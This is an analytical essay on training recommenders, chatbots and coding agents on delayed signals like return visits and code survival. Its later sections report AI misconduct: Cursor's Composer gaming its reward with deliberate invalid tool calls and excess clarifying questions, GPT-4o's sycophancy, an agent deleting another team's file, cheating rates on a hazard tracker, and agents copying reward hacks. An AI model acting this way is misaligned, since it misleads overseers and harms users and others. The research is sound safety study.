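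Recommenders, which choose the videos, songs or posts a user sees, used to rank items mainly by predicting what the user would click, like or watch longest. These immediate reactions are a poor guide to what people want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to the host of a party. A guest absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of potato chips, and the host refills it, thinking the guest loves chips. The guest may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine. A platform that assumes users want more of whatever they click makes the same mistake as the host, even if its only aim is to make users happy.

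### Training on the time until the next visit

Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, describe how the Chinese video app Kuaishou trained its recommender on return visits. The system is now several years old, but the paper sets out each step clearly. A session starts when the user opens the app and ends when they leave. During the session, the app keeps requesting small batches of videos, and each request goes as follows:

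1. **State.** The system reads the user's age, gender, location and past behaviour, along with the candidate videos.
2. **Action.** Eight existing models have already predicted how the user would react to each video, for example how long they would watch and whether they would like it or follow its creator. The policy chooses eight numbers between 0 and 4, which serve as weights for these predictions.
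3. **Ranking.** The system multiplies each prediction by its weight, adds up the results for each video and shows the six videos with the highest totals.
4. **Immediate reward.** The system adds the seconds watched to the number of likes, follows, comments and shares.
5. **Delayed reward.** When the user next opens the app, the system records how long they were away. It assigns this return time to the last request of the earlier session, and zero to all the others.

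The policy tries to keep the total return time low:

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

T₁ is the gap after the current session, T₂ the gap after the next one, and so on. With Kuaishou's γ of 0.95, the gap ten visits later counts about 60% as much as the next one. There is no discount within a session, so the effect of an early request doesn't fade as the user keeps watching. A neural network learns to estimate the discounted total of these gaps for each state and action, and the policy learns to choose weights that lower the estimate.

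Return times are noisy because people also stay away for exams and holidays. Kuaishou therefore divides each return time by a predicted return time. A separate model estimates the chance that the user will return within a cutoff, which Cai and colleagues set so that users return in time after 60% of sessions. The predicted return time is the cutoff multiplied by the chance that the user misses it.

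Suppose the cutoff is 10 hours. A frequent user with a 90% chance of returning within that time has a predicted return time of 0.1 × 10 = 1 hour. An occasional user with a 20% chance has a predicted return time of 0.8 × 10 = 8 hours. The score is the actual return time divided by the predicted one, and lower is better. If both users come back after 2 hours, the frequent user scores 2 and the occasional user scores 0.25. The system caps the score at 3 so that one long holiday can't dominate training. It also trains separate policies for very active and less active users, because the very active users would otherwise supply most of the data.

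The return time is known only hours or days later, when the policy may already have changed. Cai and colleagues give less weight to records that differ a lot from what the current policy would do. They also use the immediate reward as extra guidance and add a bonus for unfamiliar user histories so that the policy keeps exploring.

In a simulator built from Kuaishou data, the average return time was 2.04 days with a standard method that searches for good ranking weights. A basic version of the new system, which counted only the next gap between visits, reached 2.00 days. Also counting later gaps lowered this to 1.96 days, and the full system reached 1.89.

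In the live test against the same search method, the gains grew slowly for 80 days, rose sharply until day 100 and then mostly levelled off. The app-opening rate ended 0.45% higher and next-day retention 0.053% higher. Cai and colleagues regard even a 0.01% rise in retention as significant at Kuaishou's scale. A two-week test would have missed most of the gain. But the final policy gave return time and immediate reactions equal weight, so the live test can't show how much of the gain came from training on return time.

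Longer relationships are harder to learn from. In *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained another Kuaishou system on the relationship between a viewer and a creator, from first click to follow to paid gift. A viewer's encounters with one creator were so far apart that the company's logs yielded only 47% of the consecutive pairs needed for training, so they trained a model to predict the missing next encounter. Gifts had a positive rate of only about 0.01%, so the system also used clicks and views to learn about them.

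### Returning to a podcast or a saved picture

Kuaishou's signal covers everything that might bring a person back to the app. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, instead asked whether Spotify's listeners returned to the podcast that Spotify had recommended. Their system ranks new podcasts by

chance of a first listen × (1 + expected number of later days with a listen).

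Later days count if they fall within about two months of the first listen. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of trying a celebrity interview show and would then play it on two more days. Counting the first day, the show scores 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. A history show with a 6% chance and nine more days scores 0.06 × 10 = 0.6, so the system recommends it instead of the interview show, which the old system would have picked.

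The system estimates the first factor from recent responses to recommendations, and the second from listening that followed discoveries anywhere in the app, over a much longer period. This makes the slow signal far easier to learn. Maystre and colleagues calculate that estimating a recommendation's effect on all podcast listening over 60 days would take more than 120,000 times as much data, because one recommendation accounts for so little of that listening.

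In the first test, each user received a single recommendation. Among users who would have been shown different podcasts by the old and new systems, the new system increased 60-day listening to the recommended show by 81%, although fewer people tried it. Some of that listening may have replaced listening to other podcasts. A second test ran for nine weeks and measured all podcast listening. The gain was much smaller and took weeks to build up.

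Pinterest, where users save pictures called Pins to their own collections, took a similar approach. In *Save, Revisit, Retain*, Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025) trained Pinterest's ranking model to predict whether a user would save a Pin and go back to it. A return counted if the user opened the saved Pin within a week or merely scrolled past it on the same day. Same-day views were almost three times as common as openings within the week, so most positive examples probably arrived within a day, despite the seven-day window.

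The company tested the change on about 24 million users, split evenly between two groups, from late April to late June 2025. The change also increased saves most for topics such as beauty, architecture and entertainment, and reduced them for finance, health and quotes. People may return to pictures of a beautiful building more often than to pension advice, but that doesn't make the pictures more useful to them. A signal based on revisits favours content that people like to look at again over content that meets their need the first time.

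In 2026, Pinterest moved to even earlier signals. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues looked for behaviour that preceded a lasting return. They studied people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% then used it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Light browsing across many topics seemed to predict this increase, but the relationship reversed once the researchers adjusted for how many Pins a person had seen. Saves and deeper exploration still predicted the increase after the adjustment.

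The researchers turned these findings into three rewards. The first counts saves, downloads and screenshots later in the session, with less credit for those further from the recommendation. The second rewards engagement with topics outside a user's established interests. The third penalises Pins that people open and abandon almost immediately.

The first version of that penalty treated any look under one second as abandoned. Overall results improved, but a longer measurement showed that retention fell among less active users. These users often saved or clicked after even a brief look. After the researchers lowered the threshold to half a second for this group, daily and weekly use improved for both less active and more active users.

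| Study | Signal | Lag | Compared with | Effect on activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Time until the next visit | Hours to days | Search for good ranking weights | Daily active users +0.2% after 100 days |
| Maystre and colleagues | Days spent listening to a recommended podcast | 60 days | Ranking by chance of a first listen | All podcast listening +1.7% in week 8 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Return to a saved Pin | Up to 7 days | Ranking without this signal | Active users +0.1% over two months |
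| Wang and colleagues | Saves, downloads and screenshots later in the session | Rest of the session | Ranking without this signal | Weekly active users +0.1% |

Only a very large service could detect effects this small, but they are fairly good evidence that recommenders can increase return visits. All four studies measured success by activity, so they don't show whether the people who came back were better off.

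### What a return visit measures

*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for treating return visits as evidence of benefit. A person may scroll on impulse, but they have more time to reflect when deciding whether to open the app again next week. If the app wasted their time, they should gradually stop returning.

Their model assumes that each session makes further visits more likely in two ways. Content that is hard to stop consuming, which they call "moreish", creates an urge that fades quickly. Useful content has an effect that lasts longer. After time t, one session adds the following to the user's rate of visits:

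α₁β₁e^(−β₁t) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂t)

α₁ and α₂ are the numbers of extra visits that the session eventually triggers through impulse and usefulness. β₁ and β₂ are the speeds at which the two effects fade, and β₁ is larger.

Suppose a clickbait session and a useful session each lead to one extra visit on average, with fading speeds of 1 and 0.1 per day. About 63% of the clickbait session's extra visits happen within a day, compared with only about 10% of the useful session's. After a week, almost all of the clickbait session's extra visits have happened, but only half of the useful session's have. A company that measured next-day retention would therefore strongly prefer the clickbait, even though both sessions lead to the same number of extra visits in the long run.

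Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a platform can separate the effects of impulse and benefit on return visits using only the times of users' visits and what they saw. Their experiments used artificial data generated from the same kind of model, so they don't show that real impulses fade faster than real benefits. The model also leaves out long-term addiction, where return visits would be most misleading because people keep returning whatever their experience.

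Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that a reflective part of the mind decides whether to visit, but an impulsive part can keep the user there. Let q be the chance, after each item, that the user still wants more, and p the chance that an item is so hard to resist that the user automatically moves on to the next. On average, the user views 1/(1 − q) wanted items and then p/(1 − p) unwanted ones.

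Suppose q is 0.9, each wanted item is worth 1.5, and every item takes time worth 1. The ten wanted items bring a net benefit of 5, and each unwanted item reduces that by 1.

| Chance that an item is irresistible (p) | Items per visit | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 19 | −4 |

In the last row, the user foresees the loss and quits. Sessions on the platform grow longer and longer until users suddenly leave, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". Between the first two rows, the user loses three quarters of the benefit but still comes back every time. In this model, the platform can learn from retention only whether the service is better than nothing. Agarwal and colleagues consider such an all-or-nothing decision unrealistic and expect people to visit less often as a service gets worse. If they are right, a fall in visits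 would warn the platform before users quit.

Both models depend on users noticing what a service does to them. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) found evidence that people pay too little attention to how habits form and are only partly aware of their problems with self-control. In their 2020 experiment, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

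One group received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the others, which suggests that part of ordinary use is habit. Another group could set daily time limits that took effect the next day. Without payment, 89% did so, and the group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day. People were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks.

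In *Digital addiction*, a review of the results, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that people would use social media 31% less if they had no self-control problems. These problems added less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of participants, but more than 100 minutes for 13%. The participants were not a representative sample, and short videos have become far more popular since 2020.

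This is good evidence that people use these services more than they want to, but less direct evidence against judging the services by retention. The experiment measured minutes of use, and somebody who wants to spend half as long on Instagram may still want to open it every day. Allcott and colleagues also point out that people can overuse something and still gain a lot from it. Habit isn't always bad either. Maystre and colleagues tried to help listeners form habits, and a person who has come to love a history podcast may be glad of it. Return visits don't show whether the user is glad of the habit, but the limits a person sets for tomorrow give some evidence of which habits they want to keep.

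People also return because they have no choice. The payroll company's staff open their coding assistant every morning because it is the only one their employer has bought, so their return rate would barely change if the assistant got worse.

The definition of a return can also create problems. Suppose a Kuaishou user always comes back after 20 hours. Before adjusting for the user's habits, the policy's total is 20/(1 − 0.95) = 400. If the app became so annoying that the user took an hour's break in the middle of every visit, the gaps would alternate between 1 hour and 20 hours. The total would fall to about 205, and the policy would appear almost twice as good.

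### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company had used user feedback both in the reward for training the model and in the test for deciding whether to release it.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought the ratings were useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer responses that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new reward, together with other changes to the model, weakened the influence of the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Williams and colleagues had seen similar behaviour in chatbots trained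 on simulated ratings, but this model was in a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are an early signal. OpenAI measured return visits only after training, when it compared several candidate updates in A/B tests. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, cites four employees who said that users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The investigation does not describe the return rate as a training reward.

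OpenAI also had a team that judged the chatbot's tone by talking to it, which the company called a "vibe check". Members of the team felt that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and that its praise was excessive. The company had no formal test for sycophancy that could block a release, and its other evaluations looked good. It chose the numbers over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

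The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users quickly complained, including one who had received an encouraging response about a café serving soggy cereal. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. That version, from late March, was also too sycophantic according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but the company kept it because it had improved at mathematics, science and coding.

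Public complaints, rather than a fall in retention, exposed the problem. The people in the A/B test had liked the update, and HH was in general use for only a few days, so nobody knows how many of its users would have stayed for six months. They might have tired of the flattery and left, in which case a six-month test would have favoured the older version and corrected the mistake. But they might also have become attached to a chatbot that always agreed with them, and a longer test would then have made HH look even better. A brief test can't distinguish between these possibilities, and the second would be a problem for any retention test, however long.

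A chatbot's behaviour may also change as it learns more about a user. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports that models mirrored a user's beliefs more, but only if they could accurately infer those beliefs from the conversation. Someone who has talked to a chatbot for six months has given it much more information than someone in the first week of a test.

Some evidence from real users points towards attachment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't establish that heavy use harmed them, because lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often, but frequent use was still a poor sign that a person was doing well.

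The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't show how common the problem is, but OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. Groups this small barely affect an average return rate. If the 0.15% all came back every day instead of every other day, daily use would rise by less than 0.1 percentage points.

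OpenAI says it tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. In August 2025, it made GPT-5 the default model in place of GPT-4o. GPT-5 was less validating, and outside psychiatrists found it better at recognising mental health problems, but some users complained that it was cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a list of goals that included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The retention data correctly reflected that some people liked the new model less, but OpenAI couldn't tell from it whether they were worse off.

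### Release tests as a weak form of training

Retention can shape a chatbot even if no developer trains on it. If a company releases an update only when the return rate rises in an A/B test, each update effectively gets a reward of 1 or 0, and the company keeps only the updates that get a 1. This is similar to basic reinforcement learning, but the reward applies to whole versions of a model instead of single answers.

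For example, suppose a team prepares 20 updates for reasons unrelated to tone. Ten make the chatbot one point more flattering, and ten make it one point less flattering. If the team released them all, the changes would cancel out. But if flattery brings people back, and the team releases only updates that pass a reliable test of whether users return, only the ten more flattering updates pass. The chatbot ends up ten points more flattering, although none of the developers intended this and each decision looked reasonable at the time.

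Selection by A/B test puts only weak pressure on chatbots to flatter users, and has probably had only a small influence on them so far. Each yes-or-no decision about releasing a version carries at most one bit of information, whereas ordinary training can use millions of scored answers. Test results are also noisy, and most updates affect many things besides flattery. The pressure would grow if companies tested many more versions, or generated new versions automatically from the winners.

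Flattery is only one of the bad habits that a chatbot could keep if it is judged by whether users return. It might also end every answer with another question, avoid admitting ignorance in case the user tries a competitor, or teach a student a little less each day so that the student has to return. Developers could test for these habits directly before release. OpenAI's main lesson from HH was similar. In response, it added sycophancy to its release checks and allowed testers' impressions to block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

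### When changing the user pays

A recommender can get more return visits by finding what a person already likes or by changing what the person likes. Training does little to reward changing a person's tastes when the optimization horizon is short, but it can reward this when the horizon is long.

Suppose a user watches hiking videos for 5 minutes a day. They would watch angry political videos for only 3 minutes on the first day, but each day of watching adds a minute to the next day's total, up to 10 minutes.

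| Days that count | Hiking every day | Politics every day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 4 | 20 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 5 | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 10 | 50 minutes | 72 minutes |

A system that considers only today's viewing recommends hiking videos. If it counts ten days of viewing, political videos score higher because the early recommendations change the user so that later ones are more successful. The same calculation applies if the reward is return visits instead of minutes watched.

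In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), a standard Q-learning algorithm learned to recommend media in a way that changed simulated users' preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) found that a long-horizon recommender drove simulated users' preferences towards a single point. A recommender that considered only immediate engagement had no incentive to change preferences, but it did the same to a lesser degree because users' tastes still shifted in response to what it showed them.

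Carroll and colleagues propose checking for such changes before a new recommender goes live. A model learns from past data how people's choices develop, then predicts how their preferences would develop under the new system. The developer compares this with how they would develop under random recommendations, a rough substitute for having no recommender. The comparison measures how much users would have valued the recommended items if their preferences had developed in that more natural way. Training can then penalise the difference.

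In the simulation, a recommender trained with this penalty still produced engagement, and it scored better than the short-horizon one, which scored better than the long-horizon one. The method is deliberately cautious. It would also penalise a recommender that helped someone discover a lasting love of jazz, because random recommendations would rarely have had that effect. Pinterest's reward for new interests is meant to encourage this kind of change.

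How much this happens on real platforms is less clear. Both demonstrations relied on invented users, and Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how often recommenders cause manipulative changes in preferences. Kuaishou's discount factor of 0.95 per visit gives its policy a long enough horizon for the incentive to arise, but the policy can adjust only eight weights on existing predictions. A chatbot has far more ways to influence someone, since it can respond to whatever the person reveals. If a company trained one directly on six-month retention, the training would reward it when users kept returning because they had come to depend on it.

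## Coding agents judged by whether their work lasts

A company can check what happened to a coding agent's edit after three months, whereas it can't directly measure whether a chatbot left someone better off. It can also get feedback much sooner by running tests or watching how the user reacts. Developers use these three kinds of outcome differently.

| Outcome | When it is known | Use in training | Use in evaluation |
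|---|---|---|---|
| Tests pass at the end of the episode | When the agent finishes | Rewards for practice tasks | Benchmarks such as SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports with tests for the fix |
| The user's reaction | Usually within an hour | Cursor's live training | A/B tests |
| The later fate of the code: merged, kept, fixed, reverted or failed in use | Days to months | None in Cursor's published accounts | A/B tests and studies of open-source projects |

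To merge a change is to accept it into a project's main code. To revert it is to undo it.

### Scoring the steps or the result

All three signals are outcome-based because they score the result of the work. Process-based supervision scores the steps instead, for example by having someone check each line of a model's reasoning.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on the final answer alone with feedback on each step, using school mathematics problems, in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*. Models trained with final-answer feedback got about as many answers right and needed less labelling. But correct reasoning required feedback on the steps, or a reward model that imitated it. Among solutions with a correct answer, the share with faulty reasoning fell from 14.0% in the best earlier work to 3.4%.

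A right answer with faulty reasoning is like the payroll edit that stops the crash but pays people the wrong amount. Someone who reads the edit may spot the fault before the payroll runs. Process-based supervision can therefore replace some of the waiting, but only if the reader can recognise good work.

Cursor now mixes the two approaches. For Composer 2, Cursor simulated coding sessions and describes scoring the finished code for correctness, succinctness and good engineering practice. It added rewards for the way the model works, including a penalty for effort:

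C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x combines the number of turns, tool calls and tokens, while k and q set the shape of the curve. If k is 1 and q is 0.5, an extra unit of effort is penalized about a tenth as much after 99 units as it is at the start. The model therefore learns to finish easy tasks quickly but can still work for a long time on hard ones. Composer 2.5 also gets more detailed process feedback, in the form of text hints placed at faulty turns. Foresight approval relies on process feedback most, since later results don't count at all.

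### A new Composer every five hours

Cursor also trains Composer on its real users. Jackson and colleagues explain that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the agent, so practice tasks never quite match real use. The live training repeats four steps:

1. Collect billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, and turn the users' reactions into rewards.
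2. Adjust the model's weights.
3. Run the new version on a set of tests, to catch anything that got worse.
4. Release it to users.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so nearly all the data can come from the version that Cursor is training. Even then, the rewards are noisy and each update needs a large batch. Older data would make training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Suppose old sessions show that Composer asks too few questions. One update may fix this, but further training on those sessions will keep pushing the new version to ask more.

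In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses were 10.3% faster. The company reported these results for its own product, without giving margins of error, baseline rates or how long an edit had to remain to count as kept.

Survival rates can also rise without any edit getting better. Suppose an agent makes 80 easy edits, of which 95% survive, and 20 risky ones, of which half survive. The overall rate is 86%. If the agent stops attempting half of the risky edits, the rate rises to 90%. Cursor Tab was trained with a similar aim, because unwanted suggestions distract the user. Jackson and colleagues report that live training led Tab to make 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. For the same amount of use, that works out to only about 1% more accepted suggestions. When a coding agent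 skips an edit, however, it often leaves work undone.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer learned to game its reward in two ways, and both kept a likely failure from being scored.

The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make one on purpose when it was likely to fail the task. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1 and the model has a 20% chance of success. A genuine attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a discarded one has no effect on training, which is equivalent to earning 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

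The second was putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that nothing pushed it back towards editing as its questions became more common, and the editing rate dropped steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate, though the post doesn't give the new formula.

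The company needed to change what it counted, because waiting longer would have solved neither problem. A discarded attempt still has no score after three months, and a question leaves no code behind that could fail.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes gaming more likely but harder to get away with, because real users are trying to get something done and will object. They write that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model, and that each attempt at gaming works like a bug report. This is fair for faults that users see within the hour, but the payroll user sees none in that time and accepts the bad edit. Gaming also works like a bug report only if somebody notices it, and in the case of clarifying questions, that required monitoring the editing rate.

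Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks and return to the user only every few hours, since the user will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. That seems right for faults that show up only when the pieces work together. But each judgment would cover many more actions, which makes credit assignment harder. A six-hour task would also outlast a five-hour training cycle, so Cursor would have to slow the cycle or accept older data. And a user who judges a payroll program the afternoon it is finished still won't have seen the payslips it produces.

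### Tests and maintainers

Maintainers, the people who look after an open-source project, decide whether to merge a change. They decide before the long-term outcome is known, but they consider things that tests miss. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 AI-written changes for SWE-bench tasks. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

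The reviewers also judged 47 human changes that the projects had already merged, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a raw rate of 34% would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' merge rates were still about 24 percentage points below their test scores. Roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

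Some rejected changes were verbose or ignored the project's style. Others passed the tests but broke other code or failed to fix the problem. The result may overstate the difference between AI and human work, because human developers can normally revise their changes after feedback and the agents could not. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and METR warns that later models might do better. The reviewers are also an imperfect standard, because they rejected almost a third of the changes that their own projects had accepted.

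### When an agent inherits its own code

Benchmarks such as SWE-bench start every task from code that people wrote, but an agent that maintains a program for months has to build on its own earlier changes. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents worked through 98 milestones in sequence and their pass rate fell from 80% to 38%. *SWE-CI* (2026) tested how well 20 models keep code working through later changes and found that they struggled most with regressions, which are changes that break something that used to work.

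When an agent's pass rate falls on later tasks, its code may be getting worse, or the tasks may just be harder. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations by having agents do the same task twice, once starting from the developers' earlier code and once from the agent's own. The study took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects and made this comparison on the second and third changes. Hidden tests checked the new task and everything the earlier ones had added. The study used five coding systems, each with two underlying models, for a total of 1,996 paired tasks.

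| Starting point | New task solved and all earlier tests pass, from developers' code | The same, from the agent's own code |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Agent's own code already fails earlier tests | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Agent's own code passes all earlier tests | 54.3% | 56.6% |

Counting only the new task, the solve rate was 5.6 percentage points lower for agents that started from their own code. The gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third.

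In one example, the agent's first change split some text incorrectly. On the next task, the agent reused the faulty logic and failed, though it had solved the same task when it started from the developers' code. About two thirds of the later tasks began with code that already failed an earlier test, and agents almost never repaired it. But when the inherited code passed all the earlier tests, agents did as well with their own code as with the developers'.

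This is encouraging for early signals. Most of the later trouble in these projects came from faults that a good test could have caught on the first day, and they were found late only because that test was missing. If the payroll company had a test that compared each payslip with the correct amount, it could find errors without waiting for the payroll to run.

The result has limits, though. The median project had only 1,744 lines of Python, and each sequence had only three changes. The study measured how hard the code was for another agent to build on, so people might still find it harder to maintain. The agents also never saw or trained on the hidden tests. If a company used such tests as a reward, an agent might learn to pass them while leaving other faults in the code.

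### What happens to merged code

Code in real projects can be tracked for longer. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) follows the lines of code that people and AI agents added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. It compares them using a hazard ratio, which is 1 if agent and human lines are equally likely to be changed or removed at any given time, and above 1 if agent lines are more likely to be changed or removed.

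The ratio for changes of any kind was 1.11, which was not significantly different from 1. For corrective changes such as bug fixes, it was significantly above 1, at 1.49. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the lines written by agents and 2.7% of those written by humans. Both kinds of code received fixes fastest in the first few weeks, and the gap between them appeared early. Reverts were too rare to show a clear difference.

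A company that rewarded its agent for lines that survive would therefore miss the main difference, because it would treat a bug fix and a planned improvement alike. Counting only corrective changes would be better, but Xia and Miller inferred each change's purpose largely from its author's message. Agents made close to half of the bug fixes to agent code, so an agent trained on this signal might learn to describe its fixes as tidying up, or to leave its own bugs alone.

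The effect also varied widely between projects. For each 10-point increase in the share of changes that a project merged without review, the extra maintenance of agent code rose by about 6%. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that code can fail later because nobody reviewed it, as well as because the agent wrote it badly. A reward based on later failures would reflect both causes.

Other studies have found different results. *Will It Survive?* found that agent code lasted longer than human code, with a hazard ratio of 0.83 for modification of any kind, when every merged change counted equally, but the difference was not significant when every line counted equally. The paper illustrates the effect of this choice with a hypothetical project that merges 100 changes. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody touches.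 As a result, 91% of the lines are modified but only 1% of the merged changes are.

The follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tried 88 combinations of such choices. Code from closely supervised agents, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted longer than human code in more combinations than chance would explain. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on the statistical method. In comparisons across projects, 15 of 22 analyses found that its code was modified sooner than human code when they treated each line as independent evidence, but only 3 did when they accounted for a single later change often affecting many lines in the same project. The higher rate of corrective changes that Xia and Miller found also depended on how changes were classified.

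The choice of how to identify a change's purpose has a fairly clear answer. When the researchers tested methods against 618 human labels, language models agreed with people about as well as two people agreed with each other, and keyword rules did much worse. But a company using code survival as a reward would still have to choose what to count, and the agent would learn to exploit whatever that choice leaves out.

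### How often current agents cheat

The need for late checks depends partly on how often an agent cheats. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures this for 20 models on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

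The table combines rates from Gray Swan's site with rates from an InternetUA news report, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
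| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Switching from the worst of these models to the best would cut this kind of cheating by almost 99%, and wouldn't require waiting for late outcomes. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared, and it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. A check of the free space would have passed, and the other team would have found the problem later. Gray Swan's testers knew what to look for, so they could catch it immediately. The tracker can't measure kinds of cheating that no scenario covers, and late outcomes would be most useful for detecting those.

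How often agents exploit loopholes also depends on the task and on what the agents have seen. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in text games and found that most models exploited them more often as the games got harder. Low rates on ordinary tasks may therefore not hold for difficult ones.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected.

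This is another drawback of waiting. If a bad edit stays in the codebase for three months, other agents may read and copy it before anyone traces a failure to it. Penalising the first agent then leaves the copies in place, and a note in the code marking the edit as rejected may not stop the next agent from using the same trick.

### Training on outcomes that are months old

Cursor's published accounts don't describe training an agent on outcomes measured weeks or months later. The studies of merged code measure such outcomes but don't use them for training. Another company may have trained an agent on them without publishing the work.

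A popular coding agent could supply enough edits to detect a small improvement in how well its work lasts. Suppose 4% of its edits need a bug fix within 180 days, and a company wants to detect a drop to 3.6%. The standard rule for A/B tests gives 16 × 0.04 × 0.96 / 0.004² = 38,400 edits for each version. But Cursor would have replaced the tested version months before the results came in.

Access to the results may be a bigger problem. The company that trains a coding agent usually doesn't run the software the agent edits. The payroll company knows about the wrong payslips, but it would have to trace them to an edit and then tell the agent's developer. Many businesses would hesitate to share records of their own failures.

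If nobody has published a result of this kind, that is only weak evidence that the method fails, because companies have commercial reasons to keep a successful reward secret and little reason to publicise an unsuccessful one. Still, the case for training coding agents on late outcomes would then rest on evidence from other kinds of system. Spotify has shown that a recommender can learn from 60 days of listening, but its system only ranks podcasts that other people made. A coding agent writes the work that is later scored, and often the tests, commit messages and later fixes that help determine the score.

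## Choosing how long to wait

Suppose the payroll company could score its assistant's work after a minute, a month or six months. A score after a minute is precise but easy to game. Waiting longer makes the score harder to game but much noisier, and leaves time for fewer rounds of improvement in a year. The model below combines these considerations, using numbers invented for illustration.

### Keeping the version with the best score

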